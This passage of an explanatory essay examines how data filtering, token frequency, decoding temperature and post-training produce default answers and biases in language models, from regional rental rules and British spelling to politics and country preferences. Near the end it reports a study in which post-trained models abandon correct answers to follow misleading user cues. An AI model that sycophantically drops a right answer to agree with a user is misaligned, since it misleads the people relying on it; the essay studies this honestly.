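### Filters of 2025 and 2026

The newspaper and AboutMe studies tested filters from 2020 to 2023. Nobody appears to have repeated them on the filters used to build current corpora, and the evidence on these newer filters is indirect. A May 2026 review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, still relies on those two studies when it states that quality filters exclude communities.

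*K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, describes scoring 7.75 billion web pages with three classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's and one that, like DCLM's, uses answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" as reference texts. Deas and colleagues included both FineWeb-Edu's classifier and DCLM's among their 16. Two of the three exceptions to their result were classifiers trained on Wikipedia, so at least one of the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers gave lower scores to the documents labelled as African American Language.

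Newer classifiers also respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Averages from two classifiers associated with Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus rose by just over 0.4. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of pages passed the threshold of 3 only after rewriting. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. The rewriting may have tidied or altered some content, so style need not explain the whole increase. Even so, a filter meant to measure educational value favors people who write like an encyclopedia, much as the GPT-3 filter did with Wikipedia among its reference texts.

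Developers now use the scores differently. The K2-Horizon team ranks each page by the highest of its three scores, so a page that one classifier underrates can still rank high. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues sort pages into 24 topics and compare each page only with others on the same topic. They discard the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic and repeat the best pages up to seven times. Pages about housing no longer have to outscore pages about science, which should weaken the strong topic effect seen in the older studies. But a town's plain notice about housing still competes with polished articles on the subject, and repetition increases the advantage of the articles that score best.

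A single quality threshold can also remove a larger share of the text in some languages than in others. *propella-1* (2026) compared six European languages in FineWeb-2 and found that their distributions of quality and commercial content differed.

This evidence suggests that current filters still give encyclopedic prose higher scores, though some developers have reduced how much a page's subject affects its score. It doesn't establish whether pages from poorer or more rural places still score lower.

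### What developers gain

Filtering produces better models with the same amount of computing, at least on the tests that developers use. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), one-billion-parameter models each trained on 100 billion tokens in English and 20 other languages. Keeping only the top 10% of pages raised the average score over nine benchmarks from 0.385 to 0.408. The largest gain, from 0.388 to 0.477, was on ARC, a set of school science questions. Scores on INCLUDE, which uses exam questions from many countries, rose from 0.282 to 0.295, so filtering did not reduce the regional knowledge that these exams test. The English score on HellaSwag, which asks how everyday scenes continue, fell from 0.543 to 0.528. None of these tests covers local details such as town ordinances.

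Better classifiers further reduce the computing needed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts its classifier's compute efficiency at 1.35 times that of DCLM's on general web text, which means about a quarter less computing for the same result.

Filtering helps less as computing grows. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text and on five filtered versions of it. With little computing, the filtered versions worked better. After many passes over the text, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered version, even when the test was to predict educational pages. From larger experiments, the team estimated that training on an unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations to beat training on text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules. That is roughly 700 times the computation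 needed to train a trillion-parameter model on the whole pool once, so developers still have a strong economic reason to filter.

Developers also want to remove pornography and abuse. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 papers and found eight strategies for doing so. Deas and colleagues had annotators judge texts labelled as African American Language. The annotators found more offensive or stereotyped texts among those C4's word list removed than among those it kept, although they often disagreed about individual texts.

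Filters for abuse can also remove harmless text about particular groups. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four such filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. They looked at whom a sentence mentioned, not who wrote it. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms used for C4 caught 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61% and 47%. These percentages leave out sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't show what share of all mentions would be removed. A list of slurs, by contrast, caught a smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people than of those mentioning cisgender people. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of the flagged ones, but the sample deliberately included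 many on which the filters disagreed.

### Effects on the trained model

Researchers know much less about how filtering changes a model's behaviour towards the people whose text was removed. The studies of school newspapers, personal websites and African American Language all scored text but did not train a model on what was left.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of web text. They divided a reference collection into ten parts by classifier score and measured how well each model predicted the text in each part. Stricter filtering improved prediction of the highest-scoring part but made prediction of the lowest-scoring part sharply worse. A model can therefore improve on benchmarks while getting worse at the kinds of writing that score low. If small-town notices or dialect score low, the model should handle them less well,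 but the experiment grouped texts by score and did not identify their writers.

Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier evidence that filtering on terms for a community's identity can make a model perform worse for that community. A direct test of quality filters would be to train two models that differ only in the filter, then compare their answers to questions from and about the affected groups. The result is predictable for a local rule that appeared only on one discarded page, because the model trained without that page never saw the rule. It is much harder to predict for a dialect or region that loses half its pages but keeps thousands, because the remaining pages may be enough to learn from or may be the least typical ones.

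## How frequent text becomes the default answer

If a tenant asks a language model how long her landlord can keep the deposit but doesn't name a state, the model will usually still give a number. That number depends on the mix of pages left after crawling and filtering, because training rewards a model for reproducing that mix. It also depends on how the software picks one answer from the model's probabilities. This step can turn a modest majority in the training text into the answer everyone gets.

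### A weighted average over places

Suppose that 60% of a corpus's pages about deposit deadlines concern California, 25% Texas and 15% New York. Each page gives its own state's deadline correctly, but none names the state before giving it. After the words "the landlord must return the deposit within", the next number is 21 on 60% of the pages, 30 on 25% and 14 on 15%. If a model gives these numbers the probabilities p₂₁, p₃₀ and p₁₄, its average loss at this point in the text is

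−0.60 log p₂₁ − 0.25 log p₃₀ − 0.15 log p₁₄.

The loss is lowest, at 0.94 with natural logarithms, when the model's probabilities equal the shares of pages. A model that gave 21 a probability of 98% and the other two numbers 1% each would have a loss of 1.85, because it would give too little probability to the numbers on the Texas and New York pages. Training therefore pushes the model towards probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, and away from certainty about California's number.

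For any question q that names no place, and any answer a, the same reasoning gives

P(a | q) = Σ P(l | q) P(a | q, l),

where the sum runs over all places l. The first term, P(l | q), is the probability that text with this wording concerns place l. The second, P(a | q, l), is the probability that answer a follows in text about that place. In the example, P(21 | q) = 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.60. A model doesn't need to keep a list of states or calculate this sum. The formula describes the probabilities of any model that predicts the corpus perfectly, however it arrives at them.

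The weights depend on the amount of text about each state, so a state where many law firms publish guides for landlords can outweigh a state with more renters. Errors in the pages affect the second term. If a fifth of the Texas pages had copied California's figure from a national guide, the probability of "21 days" would rise to 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, and that of "30 days" would fall to 0.20.

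The wording of the question also changes the weights. Suppose the tenant writes that she has "surrendered the premises", and this phrase is three times as common on the Texas pages as on the others. Multiplying each state's share by the relative frequency of the phrase gives 0.60, 0.75 and 0.15, which rescale to 40%, 50% and 10%. The most likely answer is now 30 days, although she never mentioned Texas. If she names Texas, its weight rises to nearly 1, and a perfect predictor answers correctly however few Texas pages the corpus contains. So the formula predicts a lean towards California only when the prompt doesn't indicate the place. Real models do worse than a perfect predictor, as experiments described below show, and post-training can change the probabilities again.

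### From a majority to a uniform answer

A model produces probabilities, and the software that runs it uses a rule to turn them into text. One rule, sampling, picks each token as often as its probability implies. If 100 tenants ask the same question, about 60 get "21 days", 25 get "30 days" and 15 get "14 days". Another rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026), so the same model gives all 100 tenants "21 days".

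A setting called temperature covers the range between these two. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, and lower values favour the answer that was already most likely.

| Temperature | "21 days" | "30 days" | "14 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
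| 0.7 | 70.2% | 20.1% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 80.9% | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.2 | 98.7% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

*Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes temperature as the main control over how varied a model's output is. Developers can also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. If the software kept only the two most likely answers here, New York's would never appear.

A low temperature can improve overall accuracy. If the tenants who ask are spread across the three states in the same proportions as the pages, sampling gives the right deadline to 44.5% of them and greedy decoding to 60%. But greedy decoding concentrates the errors in two states. Under sampling, Californians get the right answer 60% of the time, Texans 25% and New Yorkers 15%. Under greedy decoding, every Californian gets the right answer, and every Texan and New Yorker gets the wrong one. A developer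 who measures only overall accuracy will see the improvement but miss this shift in errors.

Lower temperatures concentrate answers in practice. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a test on travel destinations at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, in six settings (three airports, each paired with two personas). In all six, the top five destinations made up a larger share of the total as the temperature fell.

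A larger study of gender found a smaller effect. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared an early Olmo model with Dolma, its training corpus. For 220 occupations, they counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the job title, in a sample of 100,000 documents per occupation. Only 28 appeared more often with female words. The team then had the base model continue neutral openings about each occupation. Its output followed the corpus closely and leaned slightly further towards men. Changing the decoding settings made little difference to the base model, which seems to count against amplification. However, the lowest temperature they tried was 0.7, which only raises 60% to 70% in the deposit example, and they did not test greedy decoding.

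Thaler and colleagues found a correlation between corpus and output. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the corpus affects the output, because it reports what happened when small models were retrained on altered text. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus about 59% larger. The models' measured gender bias had grown steadily in ordinary training, but it largely stopped growing with the balanced corpus. Adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences reduced the bias only a little, so the extra text alone does not explain the change, and the proportions in the corpus cause some of the bias, at least in models of this size.

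### When the prompt names the rarer case

According to the formula, a model should give a tenant who names Texas the Texas answer, even if California's answer is more common in the training text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, tested whether models use such a cue when one answer is more common than another. They trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens so that they could control every frequency and exclude false statements. Each sequence had a shared part, a short distinguishing part and an answer. One distinguishing part always led to answer A and another always led to answer B, and sequences ending in A outnumbered those ending in B by ratios from 2:1 to 100:1.

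The researchers then gave each model the cue for B and measured how often it answered A. They divided this by how often it answered A when given the cue for A. A result of 0 means that the cue for B always prevented the common answer, and a result of 1 means that the model treated the two cues alike. This relative error rate R rose with the logarithm of the frequency ratio P:

R(P) = α log(P / P꜀),

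where α and P꜀ are constants fitted to the results. Going from 10:1 to 100:1 therefore adds as much error as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The error rate rose in the same way with the length of the whole prompt relative to the distinguishing part. In a 15-token deposit question where only the token "Texas" identifies the state, that ratio is 15.

These experiments controlled the frequencies directly, so they are causal evidence that a common answer can displace a rarer one even when the prompt contains enough information to determine which is right. The earlier *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern after fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset). In five existing models, the error rate rose with the imbalance on every task.

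The size of the effect in a current chatbot is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and random tokens have none of the associations that "Texas" gains from millions of ordinary sentences. They also found that larger models made more of these errors. That result may not extend to today's far larger models, whose training text includes a great many legal questions where "Texas" changes the answer. The errors seem most likely where the imbalance is extreme and the cue is rare, as when only a small town's name distinguishes its rental rule from thousands of pages about other cities.

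### American and British English

Language models usually write "color" unless someone asks for "colour". In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) traced this preference from training text to the models' answers. They compiled 1,813 word pairs, of which 1,538 differ in spelling, such as "center" and "centre", and 275 in vocabulary, such as "elevator" and "lift". They first counted both forms in six pretraining corpora.

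| Corpus | American share, spelling pairs | American share, vocabulary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| C4 | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| RefinedWeb | 77.3% | 68.4% |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% |
| Dolma (sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% |

The vocabulary figures are less reliable, because a count of "lift" also includes American uses of the verb and so overstates the British share.

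Post-training text also favours American forms. In 21 public datasets of example answers, human preferences and safety ratings, the pairs appeared 28.9 million times, and 76.17% of those occurrences were American. The American share in individual datasets ranged from 65.3% to 89.7%. Developers who used these datasets hoping to correct the imbalance in pretraining would mostly add to it.

American words also take fewer tokens. All nine tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) needed 12.7% to 18.7% more tokens for British vocabulary than for the American equivalents. For spelling, eight of the nine needed 2.9% to 5.4% more for the British forms, while Velvet, an Italian tokenizer, showed no significant difference. A developer can adopt this bias by reusing an existing tokenizer. StableLM 2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer splits all 1,813 pairs exactly as GPT-4's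 does.

Nayeem and Rafiei then measured whether models assign higher probability to British or American forms, using pairs of short sentences such as "The word is colour" and its American equivalent. They kept only pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens, so token count couldn't explain the difference. Five base models and their post-trained versions all assigned a lower probability to the British sentence in every pair. For the base models, the average gap in loss was between 0.19 and 0.30 per token, which makes the American version of a six-token sentence roughly three to six times as probable. A corpus that is 77% American has a ratio of about 3.3 to 1, so the gap is at least as large as the mixture formula predicts. The unanimity is a little suspicious, since some pairs, such as "catalog" and "catalogue", are fairly balanced in the corpora. Either the equal-length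 requirement removed those pairs or the artificial sentences themselves favour American forms. The gap was larger after post-training in all five models.

Finally, the researchers asked ten models 300 encyclopedic and 300 conversational questions, telling them once to answer in English and once to answer in British English. They used greedy decoding and asked for 50-word answers. A program classified each answer by how often its phrases appear in American and British books. The table gives the share of answers it labelled American for five of the models.

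| Model | Encyclopedic, "English" | Encyclopedic, "British English" | Conversational, "English" | Conversational, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 45.3% | 77.0% | 34.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7% | 42.3% | 73.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 47.3% | 69.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7% | 41.7% | 73.3% | 40.5% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74.0% | 69.7% | 73.3% | 67.0% |

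With the neutral instruction, all ten models, including those from China, France and the United Arab Emirates, gave mostly American answers. Asking for British English greatly reduced the American share in the larger models but only slightly in the three smallest. Some of the remaining American share is measurement error. The classifier was right 93% of the time in a test on news articles, and the results imply that it labels about 10% of British passages American. That error is too small to explain the American share of 42% to 51% that remained in the larger models' answers to encyclopedic questions. None of the ten models is current, so newer ones may follow the instruction better.

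The 75% in the corpora is a share of word occurrences, while the 75% in the answers is a share of whole answers, each of which can mix American and British phrases. The matching figures therefore don't show that the models reproduced the proportion in the corpora. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether greedy decoding turned a majority of one spelling into near uniformity. That would require counting how often each model wrote "color" where either "color" or "colour" would fit.

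Spelling is a clean test of the influence of frequency because "color" and "colour" mean the same thing and neither is false, so a preference for one can't come from better evidence or from a view about which answer is less harmful. For the same reason, the test can't establish much about law or values. Readers can tell which region "colour" comes from, but they can't tell which state's rule "21 days" is. British spelling also appears many thousands of times in the training data of all the models, so they can use it when instructed, whereas a small town's rental ordinance may not appear at all. Finally, a model that uses American spelling doesn't necessarily make value judgments typical of Americans.

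The study is also correlational. The same preference appears in the training text, the tokenizers, the predictions and the answers, but Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that separating the causes would require training models on rebalanced text, which they didn't do.

### Food and clothing in 110 cultures

Even when a prompt names a culture, a model can give an answer that would suit almost any other. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, gave the early Olmo model openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". For each of 110 cultures, they sampled 300 continuations about food and 300 about clothing, at temperature 1. A second model extracted the foods and garments, and the team searched Dolma for documents that could explain them.

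To decide whether the model had learned a link between, say, India and biryani, the researchers looked for documents that mention both. A document counted if it mentioned India at least as often as all other cultures combined and the two terms appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text the model could read at once. If it mentioned India less often, but at least half as often as the other cultures combined, the two terms had to be within two sentences of each other. They then calculated a score by dividing the number of documents that counted by the number that mention biryani. They repeated this for every culture for which the model had produced biryani, and called a link memorised if the culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the mean.

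An item counted as generic if the model produced it for at least half of the cultures, as it did with chicken, rice, jeans and shirts. Other items belonged to a different culture, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour, or were vaguer versions of something specific, such as a robe.

Memorised items made up a much larger share of the different items the model named than of all its answers. Of 2,370 different foods, 46% were memorised for some culture, as were 26% of 1,002 garments. But memorised items made up only 4% of the model's answers about food and 0.8% of those about clothing, while generic items made up 79% and 91%. Mexico had the highest share of memorised foods, at 42% of answers, and Trinidad had none. For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorised items.

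These differences followed frequency. The model had memorised more items for cultures that appeared in more documents, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing (1 would mean the rankings matched exactly). Almost every generic garment appeared in Dolma at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones. The more documents there were about a culture's food or clothing, the more often the model attributed those items to people from other cultures, with correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing.

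Generic answers aren't necessarily wrong, so their high share is poor evidence of error. Most people in Trinidad do wear shirts, and a model that described every Japanese neighbour as wearing a kimono would be much worse. The high share is good evidence, though, that naming a culture often changes the answer very little. The crossed items are clearer mistakes, and they made up about 11% of answers on food and 4% on clothing.

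As a check, the researchers asked 257 people born in eight of the countries which items were typical of their own culture. Their judgments agreed fairly well with the "memorised" label for clothing (an F1 score of 0.85) and less well for food (0.67), where F1 combines missed and false matches. The label is still an inference from documents, because Li and colleagues didn't remove the documents about biryani and retrain the model to see whether the answer disappeared. All the relationships with frequency in this study are correlations, and they come from one family of small models.

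### Whether harmful bias follows from the design

Many of these defaults are harmless, and a prompt can often change them. Resnik reaches a much stronger conclusion, that harmful bias is inevitable in language models as now designed. People's stereotypes shape the text that a model learns to predict, so a model that predicts it well will probably learn the stereotypes along with the grammar. It also links words that never appear together but appear near the same other words, which makes an association hard to find and remove. As his nurse example illustrated, the training objective treats a definition, a harmless generalisation and an unfair one alike.

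Resnik doesn't expect post-training to remove these biases. When developers train a model on human preferences, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the pretrained version, because otherwise it can start producing gibberish that scores well. They therefore have to balance removing bias against preserving everything useful that the model learned from the same text. He compares this to squeezing a balloon, which bulges in one place when pressed in another.

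Resnik's argument is weakest where it moves from what training rewards to what a trained model can represent. The blogger Stephen Downes doubts that models have no way to tell meanings from statistical generalisations, with good reason, because people write about the two differently. Stories about male nurses are common and make sense, while a sentence about a nurse who has nothing to do with healthcare usually needs an explanation. People also write at length about which assumptions are unfair. A model that predicts all this text well has to capture some of the difference, so the distribution of human text may contain the distinction that Resnik says it lacks.

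Resnik concedes that he has no proof that models fail to learn the distinction, but he argues that asking a model about it wouldn't settle the question. Models can describe African Americans favourably when asked directly and still respond with prejudice to text in their dialect. This shows that a model can state a norm without following it, but not that every model built this way must do so, as the word "inevitable" requires. Resnik also accepts that his conclusion depends on assumptions that could change, including that developers pretrain on a huge and largely unselected sample of human text. Some developers now use the strict filters described earlier to discard almost all of what they crawl. But these filters select for educational value and style, which doesn't remove unfair generalisations from well-written pages.

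In the comments on Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended*, a reader named Philip Taylor challenged the claim that a statistically sound inference can be improper. He argued that if most women at a medical party are nurses, it is reasonable to think that any one of them probably is. Resnik replied that even if members of some group default on loans more often, a bank may not refuse an applicant for that reason alone, because doing so ignores everything else it knows about her. This answers the case in which the bank looks only at the group, but not the case in which group membership still improves the prediction after the bank has considered her income and credit history. Statistics can't settle whether a lender is entitled to use that information.

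A tenant's address raises the same problem. A model must use it to give her the right deposit deadline, but in many places a landlord would be acting unfairly if he used it to guess whether she would pay the rent.

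## Whether the bias comes from pretraining or from later training

Pretraining supplies almost all the text that a model learns from, but chatbots also go through post-training. Anyone who wants to remove a bias needs to know which phase produced it, because repeating post-training with different examples can take days, while changing the pretraining corpus means training the model again from the start. Researchers have often assumed that models inherit their biases from the corpus. Experiments support this for some biases, but for others the evidence points to post-training.

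### Training on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text. These were a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning collection from each of two sources, news outlets and Reddit. The team first removed text that a classifier rated as hateful, so that any effect would come from ordinary partisan writing.

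The models' politics were measured with the political compass test, which asks whether they agree or disagree with 62 statements. It gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. After training on left-leaning Reddit forums, RoBERTa's social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes.

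The team then trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and false claims, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall accuracy differed little, but the errors fell on different groups. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit scored 89.8 out of 100 at detecting hate speech against Black people, and the right-leaning Reddit version scored 88.0. For hate speech against white people, the scores were 85.1 and 86.9. But the right-leaning Reddit version was the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men, so the pattern did not hold for every group. Versions trained on left-leaning text were also stricter with false claims from right-leaning media and more lenient with those from outlets such as CNN, and the reverse was true of the right-leaning versions.

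Because only the partisan text differed between versions, the experiment is good causal evidence that the content of training text can change a model's judgments. It is weaker evidence about when a chatbot acquires its biases, because neither RoBERTa nor GPT-2 had gone through the post-training that makes a chatbot. The models were also trained on the partisan text after their original pretraining, so the experiment shows that later training can shift a model too.

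### Political content in both phases

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the text used in pretraining with the text used in later training. They sampled the training data of three open models and had two other language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
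|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

Post-training text contains less political content than pretraining text, but that content is more one-sided. As with American spelling, post-training data adds to an imbalance already in the pretraining text.

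The team also tested the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, using 239 statements from European voting guides. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each version. Across the eight issues, the positions of Olmo 3's base model correlated at 0.92 with those in its main pretraining text. After the model was trained on example answers, its positions correlated at 0.96 with those in the examples.

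Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining had already established the match between data and model. However, the correlations can't show which phase was responsible, because the datasets are too similar. The four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and the post-training datasets lean the same way on every issue, so a model's positions would correlate even with text it never saw. Base models are also poor at following instructions, and Olmo 3's base model showed no significant position on two of the eight issues. Still, the results are evidence against Olmo 3's lean having begun in post-training, since the base model already leaned the same way on most issues.

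Averages over many issues can hide larger changes on single questions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and an Olmo model on seven survey questions. Post-training had a small or moderate effect on most of them but reversed the direction of the bias on several. The bias on a question about stay-at-home parenting reversed in both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A town that asks a model about one policy therefore can't tell from an average over many issues whether post-training changed the answer.

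### Biases that form early

The strongest evidence that models inherit bias from pretraining concerns stereotypes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. They measured how often a model gave the stereotype the higher probability in pairs of sentences that differ in one description, such as calling Italians lazy or diligent.

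In the smallest Olmo 2 model, this preference rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills, and changed little afterwards. The model also tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when the words in it appeared together more often in the corpus. Post-training changed the strength of stereotypes modestly and in no consistent direction. For example, stereotypes about occupations grew 14.1% stronger in Olmo 2 and 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

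The team tested whether post-training had changed the underlying associations. They disrupted the part of a sentence that named the group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype, then restored the preference by copying in internal activity from an undisturbed run. Activity from the base model worked about as well in the post-trained model as the post-trained model's own, and activity from the post-trained model worked about as well in the base model. Post-training had apparently left the associations largely in place.

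Changing the corpus does not reliably reduce bias either. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Keeping only the 10% of pages that a DCLM-style quality classifier scored highest raised one measure of stereotyping by 3.7 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another.

The test measures a model's associations more than its answers, because it compares the probabilities of ready-made sentences, which is close to what pretraining teaches. A chatbot could assign a high probability to the sentence about lazy Italians and never write it in reply to a question. A less important limit is that all these models had at most 13 billion parameters.

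In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested models' answers for cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on its own set of instructions and, separately, on the other's. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretrained starting point were more alike than models trained on the same instructions, which suggests that these biases come more from pretraining than from the instructions. The same pattern held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on two shared datasets.

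The base models showed little sign of some of these biases. One test measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much a conclusion's believability distorts a model's judgment of a logically valid argument. T5 scored −0.03 as a base model and 0.50 after its developers post-trained it, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. So a bias that appears only after post-training can still depend more on the pretrained model than on the post-training examples. But OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, so the swap doesn't show that the corpus alone was responsible.

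### Preferences between countries

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached the opposite conclusion about geopolitics. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open models from French, American and Chinese developers. Each prompt described a dispute between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft after it entered its airspace. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably, A or B, and in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably.

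The researchers used 28 pairs of countries, swapped the order of the countries in each pair, and varied which country was the aggressor. A model that really favours China should choose China on one question and its opponent on the other. The main results use the 31 of 79 scenarios in which answers usually reversed in this way. Including nearly all the scenarios did not change the direction of the results.

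They reported preferences in log-odds. If a model gives China probability P(China) and the other country P(other), its score is

log P(China) − log P(other),

using natural logarithms. A score of 0 means even odds, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and −1 means the same odds against it. Qwen 2.5, made by Alibaba, went from −0.15 in the base version to +2.91 in the chat version. At −0.15, the model gives China about 46% of the probability and its opponent 54%. At +2.91, the odds are about 18 to 1, or 95% against 5%. The difference of 3.06 means that post-training multiplied the odds by about 21.

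Six of the seven base models, including all three Western ones, scored between −0.73 and −0.15, which Bladon and Bent call near neutral. After post-training, the Western models scored −0.96 (Llama 3), −1.01 (Gemma 4) and −2.77 (Mistral). The Chinese models' results were more mixed.

| Model | Developer | Base version | Chat version | Chat version, after explaining its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
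| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 | −2.47 |

Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence that models favour their makers' countries. The French model Mistral fits this pattern poorly, because its chat version disfavoured France when prompted in English (−1.46) and mildly favoured it only when prompted in French (+0.45).

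Qwen's result is much stronger than the general pattern. It persisted when the wording changed, and telling the model to be neutral reduced the preference by only 56% on one question and 36% on the other. Qwen even favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland. Post-training is unlikely to have included examples about Zhaodong, so the preference probably spread through associations between names and countries learned in pretraining.

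Reinforcement learning can produce a shift of this size from small but consistent differences in reward. Suppose training rewards answer A with r_A and answer B with r_B, and applies the usual penalty for moving away from the base version. The ideal result is

log [P_chat(A) / P_chat(B)] = log [P_base(A) / P_base(B)] + (r_A − r_B) / β,

where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a reward difference of 0.3 adds 3 to the log-odds and multiplies the odds by about 20. Whether this happened at Alibaba is unknown. Bladon and Bent could not separate the steps of post-training, or tell a deliberate preference from a side effect of training for something else, such as safety.

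Bladon and Bent's test has several limits. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger or closed ones may behave differently. GLM's base version already had a clear preference, perhaps because its developers had included instructions in its training data. Bladon and Bent therefore excluded it from their claim that the base models were neutral. Mistral's base version gave A and B a combined probability of only 0.04% in English, so its score is based on answers the model would almost never have given.

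Forced choices can also give different results from ordinary answers. When the researchers let the chat models explain themselves before choosing, Qwen's score fell to +0.84, while Gemma's moved from −1.01 to −4.65. Qwen's actual choices were split almost evenly between China and its opponents, because it tended to choose whichever country was labelled B.

Bladon and Bent also concede that base models may hold preferences that the test doesn't reveal. One possible reason is that a base model has learned to continue texts from opposing sides. Li and colleagues found, for example, that Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposite positions on Crimea. A model trained on both could continue an article from either side well but give even odds when asked to choose between the two positions. Post-training might then make one of them the default. In that case, the content would come from pretraining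 and the choice between positions from post-training, and the title's contrast between humans and data would be overstated.

There is also evidence that the corpus affects how models write about governments. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models favour governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom, and that commercial models give more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when prompted in Chinese than in English. They attribute this to state media in the training data, though they describe the comparison between countries as correlational. This doesn't contradict the result for Qwen, because Bladon and Bent used generic disputes and deliberately left out subjects on which state media has an official position, such as Taiwan and Xinjiang.

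Post-training can also introduce a different bias, the tendency to follow a misleading cue in the prompt. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases in LLMs?* (2026) reports that base models almost never do this. In one comparison of training stages, cues made the base version abandon 5.3% of the answers it otherwise got right, compared with 57.7% after training on example answers. For most cues, the base model's internal activity gave little indication of which questions would later be affected. A chatbot that would otherwise give a Texan tenant the right deadline could therefore give her the wrong one if she writes "I think it's 21 days".

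### Models built for a region

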